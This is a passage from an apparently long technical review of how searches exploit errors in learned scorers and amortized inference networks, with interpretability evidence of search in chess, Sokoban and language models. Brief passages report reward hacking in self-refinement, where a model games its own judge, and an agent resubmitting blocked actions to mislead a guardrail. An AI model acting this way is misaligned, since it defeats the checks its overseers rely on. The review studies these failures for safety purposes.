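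*Overestimation, Overfitting, and Plasticity in Actor-Critic* (Nauman, Bortkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) tested 64 combinations of remedies on 14 simulated robot tasks. Layer normalization, a general technique that rescales the activations within a layer, reduced overestimation more than methods designed to do so. Agents with such general remedies often did better without taking the lower of two critics' ratings. The best choice still depended on the task, and layer normalization gave very poor results on one of the two sets of tasks. Much of the overestimation may plausibly have come from critics giving wild ratings to untried actions. If so, improving the ratings leaves the actor with less to exploit, while adding a second critic with similarly wild ratings helps little.

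A second scorer can still help if training keeps the two scorers different. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) trained two value functions on each other's estimates. The pair reduced overestimation across 57 Atari games and outscored an earlier method that only partly separated choosing actions from rating them. These systems choose directly among a few joystick actions, without a separate actor, so the result doesn't show that the approach would work with a trained proposer.

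### Samples that correct the scorer

In the next example, the scorer learns from exploits. An energy-based model is a scorer that assigns a number, the energy $E(x)$, to every possible object $x$ and gives that object a probability proportional to $e^{-E(x)}$, so a low energy is a high score. To learn what handwritten digits look like, the model lowers the energy of real digits and raises the energy of images that it generates. The generated images serve as negative examples, without which the model could lower the energy of everything.

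Drawing the negative examples by Markov chain Monte Carlo is slow, but a GFlowNet can draw them instead. *GFlowNet Foundations* (Bengio, Lahlou and colleagues, 2021) describes a GFlowNet as a network that builds an object in a series of random steps and learns to produce each object with a probability proportional to its score. The paper also summarizes work from 2022 by Zhang and colleagues, who trained an energy-based model and a GFlowNet together. The energy-based model supplied the GFlowNet's scores, and the GFlowNet's samples helped train the energy-based model. The trained system could generate high-dimensional binary data, such as black-and-white images of digits.

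If the scorer overrates a kind of smudge, the GFlowNet learns to draw that smudge more often. Suppose smudges grow to 5% of its samples but make up only 1% of the real images. Training then raises their energy more often than it lowers it, so their score falls until the two shares are about equal. The real images provide the outside signal by showing how often each kind should appear, so nobody has to label any single image as bad.

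This corrects the scorer only in regions the sampler visits. A GFlowNet finds high-scoring objects by learning what they have in common. Bengio and colleagues note in *GFlowNet Foundations* that if the high-scoring regions share no structure, the network has almost no chance of guessing where the next one is. An overrated region that the sampler never finds would yield no negative examples, so its score would stay too high, much as KataGo kept overrating its rings. A more thorough search against the same scorer could still find that region later, as exact search did in translation.

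### One model as writer and judge

When a single language model writes an answer, grades it and rewrites it to get a better grade, nothing outside that loop corrects its errors. Pan, He and colleagues studied this process in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024), using essay editing as the task. The judge's ratings drifted away from human judgments over successive revisions. The size of the effect depended on model size and on how much of the conversation the writer and the judge shared. No weights changed during the process, so feedback in the text was enough to cause the drift without training.

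Revision removes fewer mistakes when the writer and the judge share blind spots. Suppose a model makes a mistake in 10% of its drafts and rewrites each draft until the judge accepts it, and the judge accepts every correct draft. If the judge misses a fifth of the mistakes, about 2% of the accepted drafts contain one. If it misses four fifths because it shares the writer's blind spots, about 8% do. More rounds of revision don't lower that rate, because the remaining mistakes are ones the judge doesn't detect.

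Sharing a model doesn't always have this result, since Gemini was a useful judge of its own math solutions. A judge can often find a wrong step in a calculation by rechecking it, even if it made the same mistake when writing the solution. An essay offers fewer such checks, so a judge relies more on general impressions, which the writer can learn to influence. Explanations of real events fall between the two, since some steps can be recalculated and others can only be judged for plausibility.

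### What can correct the rating of an explanation

A scorer of hypotheses is harder to train than a scorer of digits or Go positions. Training can compare the GFlowNet's samples with real digits, but there is no equivalent collection of true explanations. The data record that the lawn was wet, but usually not why. Training can therefore use them to correct a prediction of how often lawns are wet, but they don't directly label the explanation.

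The wet-grass example shows how large an error can go undetected. With the original numbers, the chance of a wet lawn is $0.18 + 0.08 + 0.001$, or 26.1%. If the scorer halves the prior probability of rain to 0.1 and raises that of a burst pipe from 0.001 to 0.091, the sum becomes $0.09 + 0.08 + 0.091$, which is still 26.1%. Both versions fit any number of records of wet and dry lawns equally well, but the probability of a burst pipe given a wet lawn rises from 0.4% to 35%.

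Joint training doesn't solve this by itself. *GFlowNet Foundations* also describes work by Hu and colleagues (2023), who trained a GFlowNet to propose hidden structures behind the data while training a model to make the data probable given those structures. This resembles a system that proposes explanations and learns to rate them. Training favors any combination of structures that predicts the data well, so the two parts could converge on burst pipes as the explanation when the real cause is rain. A correct explanation would also have little influence on the model if the proposer never suggested it.

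The correction has to come from observations that the rival explanations predict differently. A rain gauge would record rain on 20% of nights, contradicting the 10% that the faulty scorer assumes, and water bills would show how seldom pipes burst. A hypothesis scorer trained on many connected kinds of data would be much harder to mislead than one trained only on lawns. In the 2026 Scientist AI design, Bengio and colleagues similarly require the broader pattern of evidence to anchor the meaning of latent statements. How well this works will depend on the subject. A proof checker can determine whether a proposed proof is valid, and a forecast can be checked once the outcome is known, but there may never be an observation that settles a statement about somebody's private motive.

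The design also restricts where corrections can come from. Training may depend only on a fixed dataset and the prior, and the Predictor's answers in use must not generate training updates. Bengio and colleagues impose this rule to keep the Predictor from learning to influence events. It also removes the pressure to find explanations that users reward. But relying on an overrated explanation doesn't automatically expose it, the way losing a game exposes an overrated position in Go. If the Explainer often proposes such an explanation and the Predictor rates it highly, the rating will come down only if the dataset contains evidence against the explanation and training compares the two.

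## Errors of networks trained for Bayesian inference

Researchers already train networks to output a posterior or draw samples from one, as the Predictor should. For some test problems, a slower method can compute the correct posterior, so an experimenter can measure the network's error.

An error in the network's answer can start in two places. The scorer, which here supplies the product of prior and likelihood, may rate a hypothesis wrongly, or the network may fail to turn the scores into matching probabilities. For two hypotheses $a$ and $b$, let $S$ be the score, $q$ the network's probability and $p$ the correct posterior. Then

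$$\log\frac{q(a)/q(b)}{p(a)/p(b)} = \underbrace{\log\frac{q(a)/q(b)}{S(a)/S(b)}}_{\text{network error}} + \underbrace{\log\frac{S(a)/S(b)}{p(a)/p(b)}}_{\text{scorer error}}.$$

In the wet-grass example, a burst pipe is wrongly scored at 0.2 instead of 0.001, so the scorer error for the pipe against rain is log 200, or about 5.3. An exploit needs a positive scorer error for the hypothesis that the system favors. Most research on these networks takes the scorer as given and measures the network error.

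### The amortization gap

A variational autoencoder consists of two networks trained together, usually on images. The generator turns a short list of hidden numbers $z$ into an image $x$. The inference network takes an image and returns a probability distribution over the hidden numbers that might have produced it.

That distribution has to have a fixed form, often an independent Gaussian for each hidden number. The form may be wrong for the image, for example if the posterior has two peaks. The network may also return a poor Gaussian when a better one exists. If $q^*$ is the best distribution of the permitted form for this particular image, the total error splits into

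$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \underbrace{\mathrm{KL}(q^*\,\|\,p)}_{\text{approximation gap}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) - \mathrm{KL}(q^*\,\|\,p)}_{\text{amortization gap}}.$$

The amortization gap is the error added by using one network for all images instead of fitting a distribution to each. Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018) measured it in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders* by optimizing a distribution separately for each image they evaluated and comparing the result with the network's output. They did this with independent Gaussians and with a more flexible family of distributions. The table gives the gaps on training images in nats, the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms.

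| Images | Approximation, Gaussian | Amortization, Gaussian | Approximation, flexible | Amortization, flexible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1.43 | 1.34 | 1.44 | 1.41 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 3.06 | 4.22 | 1.69 | 4.66 |
| CIFAR (simplified photographs) | 14.75 | 37.47 | 1.60 | 42.12 |

Even the smallest of these errors, with Gaussians on MNIST, totals 2.77 nats, which means the network typically assigns its own samples about 16 times the correct probability density. On the harder images, most of the error came from amortization, and using a more flexible distribution did not reduce that part.

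A larger inference network reduced this error from 4.22 to 3.09 nats on Fashion-MNIST with Gaussians. But the larger network overfitted, and on images outside the training set its answers were worse than those of a smaller network with a flexible form. *Amortized Inference Regularization* (2018) argues for limiting the inference network's capacity so that it generalizes better.

The extra error on new images is a generalization error, and the error on training images comes from limited capacity or incomplete training, so neither is an exploit. Optimizing harder against the generator's scores also reduces the gap, whereas it would make an exploit worse.

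However, these measurements don't measure scorer error, because the "true posterior" in this literature is the posterior according to the learned generator. An inference network with no gap would match that posterior exactly, but the generator might still be an inaccurate model of how the data arose.

### How the generator adapts to a weak inference network

The generator also changes to suit the inference network. Training rewards the two networks for explaining the images and for keeping the gap small, so it can favor a generator whose posterior is easier for the inference network to approximate.

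Cremer and colleagues found this by fitting Gaussians to the posteriors of both kinds of generator. On MNIST, the best Gaussian was 1.4 nats from the posterior of the generator trained with a Gaussian inference network, but 24.6 nats from the posterior of the one trained with the flexible form. On Fashion-MNIST, the gaps were 3.1 and 35.1 nats. More capable generators seem to adapt more easily, since the approximation gap fell from 3.90 nats to 1.63 as the generator grew from no hidden layers to four.

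The two kinds of generator fitted the images almost equally well, with average log-probabilities of −89.8 and −88.9 on MNIST and −97.5 and −97.4 on Fashion-MNIST. The limits of the inference network therefore largely determined the shape of the posterior.

Joint training can bias a model toward explanations that its inference network handles well. This is mostly harmless with images, because nobody needs the hidden variables to be correct, but it would matter for a system whose hidden variables are claims about the world. For example, two explanations can fit records of wet and dry lawns equally well. If the network handles only one of them well, joint training will favor that one, and the measured gap between the network's inferences and the model's will be small because the two agree.

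This error isn't an exploit either, because the scorer has adapted to the proposer rather than the proposer adapting to the scorer's mistakes. An experimenter could detect it by training the same generator with each of several inference networks. If the resulting models fit the data equally well but explain the same observation differently, the choice of inference network has influenced the explanation.

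### Sampling in proportion to the score

GFlowNets are closer to what a Scientist AI would need, because they can build structured hypotheses such as causal graphs. Bengio and colleagues explain in *GFlowNet Foundations* that a GFlowNet whose score is prior times likelihood learns to sample from the posterior. They cite a 2022 system by Deleu and colleagues that sampled causal graphs this way and compared well with MCMC and variational methods.

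A common training condition is called trajectory balance. Dall'Antonia, da Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Avoid What You Know*, write it as

$$Z\,P_F(\tau) = R(x)\,P_B(\tau \mid x).$$

Here $\tau$ is a sequence of steps that builds the object $x$, $P_F(\tau)$ is the probability that the network takes those steps, and $R(x)$ is the score. Several sequences may build the same object, and $P_B$ divides its score among them. $Z$ is a learned number that should come to equal the sum of all scores. Training minimizes the squared logarithm of the ratio between the two sides.

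If every hypothesis can be built in only one way, $P_B$ is 1 and the condition becomes $P_F(h) = R(h)/Z$, which is Bayes' rule. For the wet lawn, $Z$ is 0.261 and the network should output "rain" 69% of the time. A network trained to maximize the score would output "rain" every time. The GFlowNet objective penalizes that because the sprinkler has a score of 0.08 but would get a probability of zero.

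The penalty only works if the sprinkler comes up during training. A sampler that always answers "rain" and learns only from its own output can set $Z$ to 0.18. Both sides of the equation then equal 0.18 for every sample it draws, so its training loss is zero. The scorer made no mistake, but the sampler gives rain a probability of 100% instead of the correct 69% because it never samples the sprinkler.

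Developers therefore add random exploration, but this may not be enough. Suppose each construction step offers two options and the sampler chooses at random 10% of the time. An option it would otherwise never take then has a probability of 5%. A hypothesis that needs five such options comes up about once in 3 million attempts, even if everything else goes right. Dall'Antonia and colleagues tested a sampler with this kind of exploration on two concentric rings of high-scoring objects. It put most of its probability on one ring and too little on the other. To correct this, they add a second GFlowNet that searches for high-scoring objects the main one produces too rarely.

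Another paper from the same group, Dall'Antonia, Csillag and Mesquita (2026), in *Rethinking GFlowNet Training*, shows that training can even drive a sampler away from its own errors. If $L$ is the loss on a sequence and $Q$ the distribution that training samples from, the full gradient of the average loss is

$$\nabla\, \mathbb{E}_Q[L] = \mathbb{E}_Q[\nabla L] + \mathbb{E}_Q[L\,\nabla \log Q].$$

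Following the $\nabla L$ term corrects errors on the sequences the sampler produces. Following the $\nabla \log Q$ term lowers the average loss by making sequences with large errors less common, so the errors remain but no longer show up in training. Standard GFlowNet training omits this term. Reversing its sign to find large errors makes sequences with large errors more common, including those the sampler already produces too often. The paper's method therefore reverses the sign only for sequences the sampler produces too rarely.

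That runaway hypothesis would look much like an exploit, because the system would keep returning a hypothesis that should be unlikely. But the scorer would have rated it correctly. To find out whether the sampler or the scorer is at fault, an experimenter can compare the sampler's odds for two hypotheses with the odds their scores imply. A mismatch suggests an error in the sampler. If the odds match but are wrong, the sampler has reproduced the scorer's error.

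Some departures from the target remain however long training lasts. *Path-dependent Discrete Amortized Inference* (da Silva, Whitammer and Lahlou, 2026) describes a partly built graph in which a common type of network can't distinguish two possible edges. It has to give both the same probability, so it produces the two resulting graphs equally often even when their target probabilities are 90% and 10%. It therefore produces the unlikely graph five times too often, even with perfect scores and unlimited training. Letting the network use the order in which it built the graph solves the problem in this example, and larger or differently designed networks might also solve it. The example shows that overrating a hypothesis isn't enough to establish an exploit.

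Raykov and Veiga (2026), in *Information-Geometric Forward Policy Training in GFlowNets*, contrast GFlowNets with MCMC, which keeps checking its proposals against the target while it runs. A GFlowNet is checked against the target during training, so anything that training rarely sampled stays largely unchecked. They adjust each update according to how much it changes the sampler's distribution rather than the weights. They report that this can improve convergence and the match to the target, including on real protein-signaling data.

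Sampling candidates in proportion to their score helps when the scorer is imperfect, because the candidates are varied. *GFlowNet Foundations* mentions a scheduling system that used a quick estimate of running time to propose schedules, then tested them on the expensive hardware. If the estimate overrates one kind of schedule, the system still tests other kinds. The benefit depends on testing the candidates with something other than the scorer.

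### Data the simulator would not produce

In many sciences, researchers can simulate data but can't write down its likelihood. They draw parameters from the prior, run the simulator, and train a network to recover the parameters from the simulated data. Training maximizes the log-probability the network gives to the parameters that produced each data set. Training uses no learned scorer, so the network has nothing to exploit.

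These networks can still fail badly on real data that the simulator would rarely or never produce. In *Detecting Model Misspecification in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Neural Networks*, Schmitt, Bürkner and colleagues (2024) first tested this on a problem with a known answer, estimating two means from 100 pairs of noisy measurements. They changed the prior, the spread of the measurements or the type of noise, then compared the network's estimates with the exact posterior means. The error generally grew with the size of the change.

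The exact calculation shows why a shifted prior can be hard for a network. Suppose the prior is a standard Gaussian, the noise variance is 1, and 100 measurements average 5. The posterior mean is then $500/101$, or 4.95, and the same formula works for any average. But a network trained on simulations from this prior would have to extrapolate from much smaller values, because the prior produces a mean above 5 only about once in 3.5 million simulations.

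The errors also depended on how much information the network kept. Changes in the measurements' spread or noise did little harm when the network compressed the measurements into two numbers, which is enough for two means, but caused larger errors when it used four. The two-number network had probably learned to ignore the spread, so an unfamiliar spread couldn't distort its estimates.

A test on models of human reaction times separates the network's error from the simulator's. Schmitt and colleagues compared the network with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow but accurate form of MCMC, using the same model for both. On clean data, the two posteriors were nearly identical. When the experimenters replaced 10% of the reaction times with fast guesses, long lapses of attention or a mixture, the two disagreed considerably. Both methods assumed that no such contamination occurred, so the disagreement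 came from the network. (The Monte Carlo answer could also be wrong about the person tested, since lapses distort the exact posterior of a model that ignores them.)

*Testing and Improving the Robustness of Amortized Bayesian Inference for Cognitive Models* (2024) found the same weakness. Networks trained on clean data were highly sensitive to contamination, but including contaminated examples in the training data made them more robust. We would expect this from a generalization error, because the added examples made contaminated inputs familiar.

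Developers treat the problem as current. *BayesFlow 2* (2026), which describes a software package for this kind of inference, warns that the network can drift away from the posterior of its own model and reflect its training distribution instead. One remedy it lists is a self-consistency loss, which builds on a rearrangement of Bayes' rule:

$$P(d) = \frac{P(h)\,P(d \mid h)}{P(h \mid d)}.$$

The right side must be the same for every hypothesis. On the wet lawn, rain gives $0.18/0.69$ and the sprinkler $0.08/0.31$, both about 0.26. Training can therefore penalize differences in this value between hypotheses on real data, even when the true hypothesis is unknown. This penalty moves the network toward the correct posterior for its model if the likelihood is exact, but if the likelihood is learned, it would move the network just as strongly toward the scorer's errors.

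Sometimes the input data can show that a network's answer may be wrong. Schmitt and colleagues trained the summarizing part of the network so that its summaries followed a standard Gaussian distribution, then checked whether summaries of real data did the same. In an epidemic model, five real data sets were enough to detect a mismatch reliably. They found this check more dependable than inspecting the answers, because a wrong posterior can look reasonable. In the two-means problem, however, the check missed changes in spread and noise when it used a two-number summary, but those changes also affected the estimates least.

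An exploit could occur on familiar inputs. The faulty pipe score, for example, would mislead a search on ordinary lawns. Errors that occur mainly on inputs a detector flags as unusual are evidence of poor generalization. If the errors occur on familiar inputs and involve the same few hypotheses, the scorer is the more likely cause.

In *Adversarial robustness of amortized Bayesian inference*, Gloeckler, Deistler and Macke (2023) searched for small changes to the input that would mislead inference networks. On several benchmark tasks and a problem from neuroscience, almost imperceptible changes could drastically alter the posterior, and simulations from the altered posterior looked highly unrealistic. A detector for unusual inputs might well miss changes this small.

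The search here compared inputs, not hypotheses. The inference network only had to respond badly to the input it received, so its mistake is still a generalization error. The attack on KataGo was similar. An AI agent that kept resubmitting a blocked action could mislead a guardrail in the same way, even if the guardrail's network never compared hypotheses internally. Gloeckler and colleagues made networks more robust to such attacks by penalizing them during training for responding too strongly to small changes in the data.

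### Refining the answer at run time

A developer can also use the network's answer as a starting point and refine it with further computation on the particular input. *A Tutorial on Deep Latent Variable Models of Natural Language* (2018) suggests this for variational autoencoders, using an optimizer to improve the inference network's first guess. This refinement is aimed directly at the amortization gap.

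Choi, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforced Sequential Monte Carlo for Amortised Sampling*, combine a trained sampler with sequential Monte Carlo. This method builds many candidates, called particles, side by side. As they grow, it gives more weight to those whose score is high relative to how often the sampler proposes them, and it can copy heavy particles and drop light ones. In the simplest case, a finished hypothesis has the weight

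$$w(h) = \frac{S(h)}{q(h)}.$$

As the number of particles increases, the weighted sample approaches the distribution that the scores define. Choi and colleagues also train the sampler on the particles, so it learns about regions it would otherwise miss. On artificial targets with several peaks and on the shapes of a small molecule, alanine dipeptide, their method matched the target better than earlier amortized and Monte Carlo methods.

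In these experiments, the program could calculate every score exactly. The wet-grass example shows what may change when the score is learned. Suppose an imperfectly trained sampler gives 60% to rain, 35% to the sprinkler and 5% to a burst pipe. The table shows the results that a large number of particles would produce from this answer.

| | Rain | Sprinkler | Burst pipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampler before refinement | 60% | 35% | 5% |
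| Refined with exact scores | 69% | 31% | 0.4% |
| Refined with the faulty pipe score | 39% | 17% | 43% |

Refinement removes the sampler's error, so with exact scores it reaches the correct posterior. With the faulty score, the refined answer agrees better with the scorer but is much further from the truth, because the sampler had rarely proposed pipes and this had offset the scorer's error.

As with averaging over a limited number of proposals, adding particles makes this worse because one of them is then more likely to represent a burst pipe.

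A fairly simple experiment would separate the two cases. A researcher could take a simulator with a known likelihood, train a second network to estimate that likelihood, and refine the same sampler first with the exact likelihood and then with the learned one. If adding particles brings the answer closer to the truth with the exact likelihood but further from it with the learned one, errors in the learned likelihood are responsible. If adding particles helps in both cases, the sampler was the weaker part. Exact search in machine translation is a partial precedent because it used a learned score, but it looked for the single best output and didn't sample.

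The Scientist AI would have to work mostly with learned scores, so extra computation at run time could improve or worsen its answers. When the Predictor answers in a single pass, it produces no separate score to compare with the answer. An investigator could then divide its error into the two parts only by finding a score for each hypothesis in its activations.

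## How much search has been found inside trained networks

Researchers have looked for candidates and scores mainly in the activations of game-playing networks. The possible moves in a game are known in advance, and a separate program can work out which are good, so researchers know what to look for. To produce exploits the way best-of-n does, such a network would have to represent several candidates, rank them, compare enough of them to matter and act on the result.

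### Probing and patching

A probe is a small model, usually a linear one, that a researcher trains to predict some fact from a network's activations. For example, a probe might predict where a chess player's move after next will land. If the probe succeeds on new positions, the activations contain that information, but it may have no effect on the network's output.

Activation patching tests whether the network relies on the information. Researchers run the network on two nearly identical inputs, such as a chess position and the same position with one pawn moved. They then run the first input again, but replace the activations in one part of the network with those from the second input. If the output changes a lot, the network was relying on something in that part that differed between the two inputs. Researchers also use ablation, which sets a part's activations to zero, and steering, which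 shifts activations in a chosen direction.

A probe can find only what the researcher thought to look for, so a failed probe is weak evidence that the information is missing. Patching can show that a stored future move affects the network's output without showing whether the network compared it with other moves.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a leading chess engine that normally combines a network with a tree search, as AlphaZero does. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the network on its own. It has 109 million parameters in 15 layers and keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares. It reaches a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess with one pass per position and no tree search.

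In one puzzle used by Jenner and colleagues, White sacrifices a knight on g6, a pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. For each puzzle, they altered the position slightly, in a way that changed Leela's preferred move but had little effect on a weaker network. They then patched one square at a time. In the middle layers, the square where White's second move would land (h4 in this puzzle) was unusually important. Patching it in layer 10 lowered the log odds of the correct first move by an average of 1.88, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential of the unrelated squares would have reduced it only to about 37%.

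A probe predicted White's second move correctly in 92% of the puzzles. Jenner and colleagues also found a component that often carried information from the later move's square back to the first move's square. Removing that single connection lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles.

So a future move influences Leela's choice of the present one within a single forward pass. But these tests followed only the best line of play, so they could not show whether the network had compared it with others. They also covered only the 22,500 puzzles, out of 900,000, that Leela solved and the weaker network did not. Jenner and colleagues do not claim that Leela looks ahead in every position.

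*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the tests to the fifth and seventh moves, counting both players' moves. Probes identified the seventh move more often than in a network with random weights, but their accuracy was low. The results also varied with the type of puzzle. One component mattered a great deal when the opponent captured the sacrificed piece, but much less in other puzzles. The network seems to have learned something more like a collection of tactical skills than a general search procedure.

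Cruz also analyzed 609 puzzles to test whether the network considers alternative lines. Altering the squares that mattered for one line often led the network to choose the other. This is the best evidence from chess that the network represents more than one candidate. The network could be switching because it looks ahead along both lines, or because it recognizes two tactical patterns and follows the stronger one.

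A network can also work out the right move and then play a different one. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) passed each layer's activations through Leela's output stage to see which move the network would choose if it stopped at that layer. They collected 8,648 "forgotten" puzzles, in which the network would have chosen the winning move at a middle layer but did not choose it at the final layer. Nearly half of these puzzles ended in checkmate. When they repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests on these puzzles, the look-ahead appeared to work much as it did in solved puzzles, although its effects were somewhat smaller.

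In 68% of the forgotten puzzles, the network replaced the winning move with a quiet one, such as a move that neither captured nor gave check. Sandmann and colleagues found that the late layers increasingly favored safe play. To test whether this caused the errors, they steered the activations in layer 13 so that the network put less weight on the opponent's threats. This recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

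That figure somewhat overstates how many solutions the network had found and suppressed. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same steering solved 519 more puzzles but lost 129 that the network had solved before. The percentages Sandmann and colleagues report imply that a little under half of those 519 were puzzles that no layer had solved. Steering must therefore have done more than recover solutions the network had already found. It also made the network more aggressive, which helps in puzzles because the winning move is often a sacrifice. The patching and ablation results are better evidence that the network had worked out the forgotten solutions.

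These errors don't look like exploits. Leela's network also estimates a player's chance of winning from a position. In 97% of the forgotten puzzles, this estimate was higher after the correct move than after the move the network chose. If the network had exploited the estimate, the estimate would have been higher after the chosen move.

The training procedure didn't cause these mistakes either. Leela learns to match the results of a tree search, and on these puzzles that search would have spent an average of 93% of its visits on the correct move. But positions like these probably never came up in training. The network seems to have learned that safe moves are usually good and applied this where it was wrong, which is a generalization error. The same preference for safe moves might sometimes protect Leela from exploits, by making it reject an unsound sacrifice that its look-ahead had overrated.

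### Competing paths in Sokoban

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets, usually four of each on a small grid. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. Several studies have examined a type of network called DRC, which earlier researchers trained to play the game by rewarding good results. It has no built-in model of the game and no programmed search, but it is recurrent. Its three layers run three times before each move and carry their activations over to the next move.

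In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict, for each square, which way the player would next push a box off it. Probes that read the network's activations did far better than probes that read the board itself, so the network had computed information about its future moves. Drawn as arrows on the board, the predictions usually traced connected paths from boxes to targets.

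Bush and colleagues then watched these maps change as the network ran. Several paths grew at once, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. In one level, the network first represented a short route that turned out to be blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. They concluded that the network had learned something like bidirectional search, which works from both ends until the two sides meet. They also found that changing the represented plan changed what the player did.

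Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) used similar probes in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* but were more cautious about calling this search. They define a plan as a sequence of future actions, whereas a search has to generate several complete or partial plans, evaluate their predicted outcomes and select the one with the highest value. A network could therefore have a plan without having searched for it.

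The evidence for a plan is strong. The probe predicted at least 90% of box movements 50 steps in advance. When the researchers edited the activations to make a box go in a particular direction, it did so 49% of the time. The success rate rose to 83% when they tried every alternative direction and counted a success if any of them worked without obviously ruining the level.

The plan also improved with more computation. Taufeeque and colleagues gave the network extra thinking steps by showing it the starting position repeatedly before letting it move. Six thinking steps raised its success rate by 4.7%, and the represented plan became longer and more accurate. The network had also learned to gain computing time on its own. It often walked in a circle before pushing anything, although each step slightly reduced its reward. Six thinking steps removed about three quarters of these early circles.

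They found much less evidence of search. One plan could replace another over time, but they found no two plans represented at once and no mechanism for choosing between them. A probe trained to find the value of each plan failed. The levels that needed more computation from the network also weren't the ones on which A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine more positions. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search by their definition.

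In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, an overlapping group of researchers (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) traced how the network builds its plans. They found that certain activations, which they call path channels, directly represent the direction in which a box will leave a square. Erasing what the path channels had stored from earlier steps lowered the success rate by 58%, compared with 11% for the other channels. There were more path channels than other channels, but erasing only as many path channels as there were other channels still lowered it by 41%.

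The network first activates path channels next to the boxes and targets. Its weights then extend each path about one square at a time, forward from a box or backward from a target. A wall or other obstacle produces negative activation, which spreads back along the path and erases the steps leading to it. When two directions compete at the same square, each suppresses the other until only the stronger remains.

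To test this last step, Taufeeque and colleagues built a level with two equally good routes for a box, right then down or down then right. Both routes appeared in the network's activations at first, but the slightly stronger one soon suppressed the other. When they removed the weights connecting the two directions, both routes stayed active. The network had therefore represented two candidates at once and selected one. The 2024 study had looked for this behavior and not found it.

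The circuit also suggests why the probe for plan values failed. The network appears to have no single number that rates a whole plan. Each path channel has its own activation, which rises near a target and falls near an obstacle, and selection happens one square at a time. In 2025, Taufeeque and colleagues compared these activations to a value function, but the activations don't record a path's length, even though every step reduces the reward. The network usually chooses shorter paths because they connect a box to a target sooner, and the researchers used this to make it take the longer of two routes.

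Much of the disagreement is therefore about definitions. Bush and colleagues require a network to form plans, evaluate them by their predicted consequences and act on them. A network that changes its plan when the plan meets an obstacle satisfies this definition. The 2024 definition also requires the network to choose among competing plans by their value. The circuit only partly meets this requirement, because it compares pieces of plans using a rating that omits something the reward includes. This seems to be a weak and local form of internal search. The 2025 paper presents the network as a proven case of a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that itself pursues a goal through internal reasoning. Whether that label fits makes little difference to the risk of exploits, which depends on how the network chooses one path over another.

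A path chosen because it connects first could be a bad one, for example if it pushes the first box where it will block the others. The network does make mistakes like this. On levels that it solved only when given six thinking steps, it pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early when it didn't have them. But extra computation corrected these mistakes, whereas considering more candidates would make exploits more common. The network's success rate fell slightly beyond 16 thinking steps. More search may have led it to worse plans, or it may have handled an unfamiliar situation badly, since it never receives the same position so many times in an ordinary game.

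### Planning within one pass of a language model

*The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) measured how many steps ahead language models can plan without writing out intermediate steps. The task used a star-shaped network of points, with several branches of equal length running out from a central point. The model received a shuffled list of connections and a target at the end of one branch, and had to name the first point on the path from the center to the target. Every branch looks the same near the center, so the model has to follow the connections to do better than guessing.

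The results depended much more on training than on size. A small network with 1.6 million parameters, trained from scratch, learned to solve problems with branches three steps long. Fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B, which are vastly larger, learned to solve problems with branches of five steps. GPT-5.4, which the researchers could not fine-tune, reached seven steps with its written reasoning switched off and a few solved examples in its prompt. The bar for success was low, since Xu and colleagues counted a model as successful if it did detectably better than chance with at least one number of branches.

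Models fine-tuned on problems with six or more steps only guessed at random. But some models that had learned from shorter problems did better than chance on problems with up to eight steps. Models could evidently carry out longer calculations than they could discover during training, which rewarded only a correct final answer and not partial progress. Xu and colleagues contrast this with a 2025 experiment by Saparov and others, in which even small networks trained on a mix of shallow and deep problems learned to plan at least 15 steps ahead almost perfectly.

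The ceiling of five or seven steps therefore depends partly on the training data. General training data contain many problems of mixed difficulty, which could serve as such a curriculum in some subjects. Xu and colleagues' results suggest that they haven't done so for star graphs, at least in models up to GPT-5.4.

A network can plan several steps ahead without comparing several candidates. The obvious way to solve a star graph is to start at the target and follow the connections back to the center, which involves only one branch. The small network appears to have learned this method. When it solved problems with three or more branches, its attention (the mechanism by which a language model draws on other parts of its input) was concentrated on the branch that led to the target, and when it failed, its attention was spread about evenly over all the branches.

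The large models also made errors that fit this method. When the smallest of them, Qwen2.5-7B, was given problems deeper than its training problems, 95% of its wrong answers were points on the correct branch but too far from the center. It seems to have started from the target and stopped too soon. A model that works this way can solve a problem with ten branches without rating one branch against another, so its mistakes would not be exploits.

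Models can also plan within each pass while writing out their reasoning. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, trained probes to predict a model's final answer from its activations at each point in the text. On one task, the model had to decide whether a digit appeared an even or odd number of times in a list. The probe did little better than guessing until the model had counted the last digit, and then was right more than 90% of the time. On simpler questions, the probe could often predict the answer early, but only roughly.

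On tasks that need many steps, the models did not seem to work out the answer first and then write a justification for it. This makes it more likely that written reasoning shows part of how the models reach their answers. But the probes tested for the eventual answer, not for rejected alternatives, so they cannot rule out small comparisons between alternatives within a single forward pass.

### Search trees in written reasoning

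Written reasoning falls between explicit and internal search. The model itself generates the candidates and chooses among them, as in internal search, but it writes many of them down, so a researcher can read and delete them. Written reasoning also allows much more computation than a single pass through the network, since the text can run to thousands of words and the model can use everything it has written so far.

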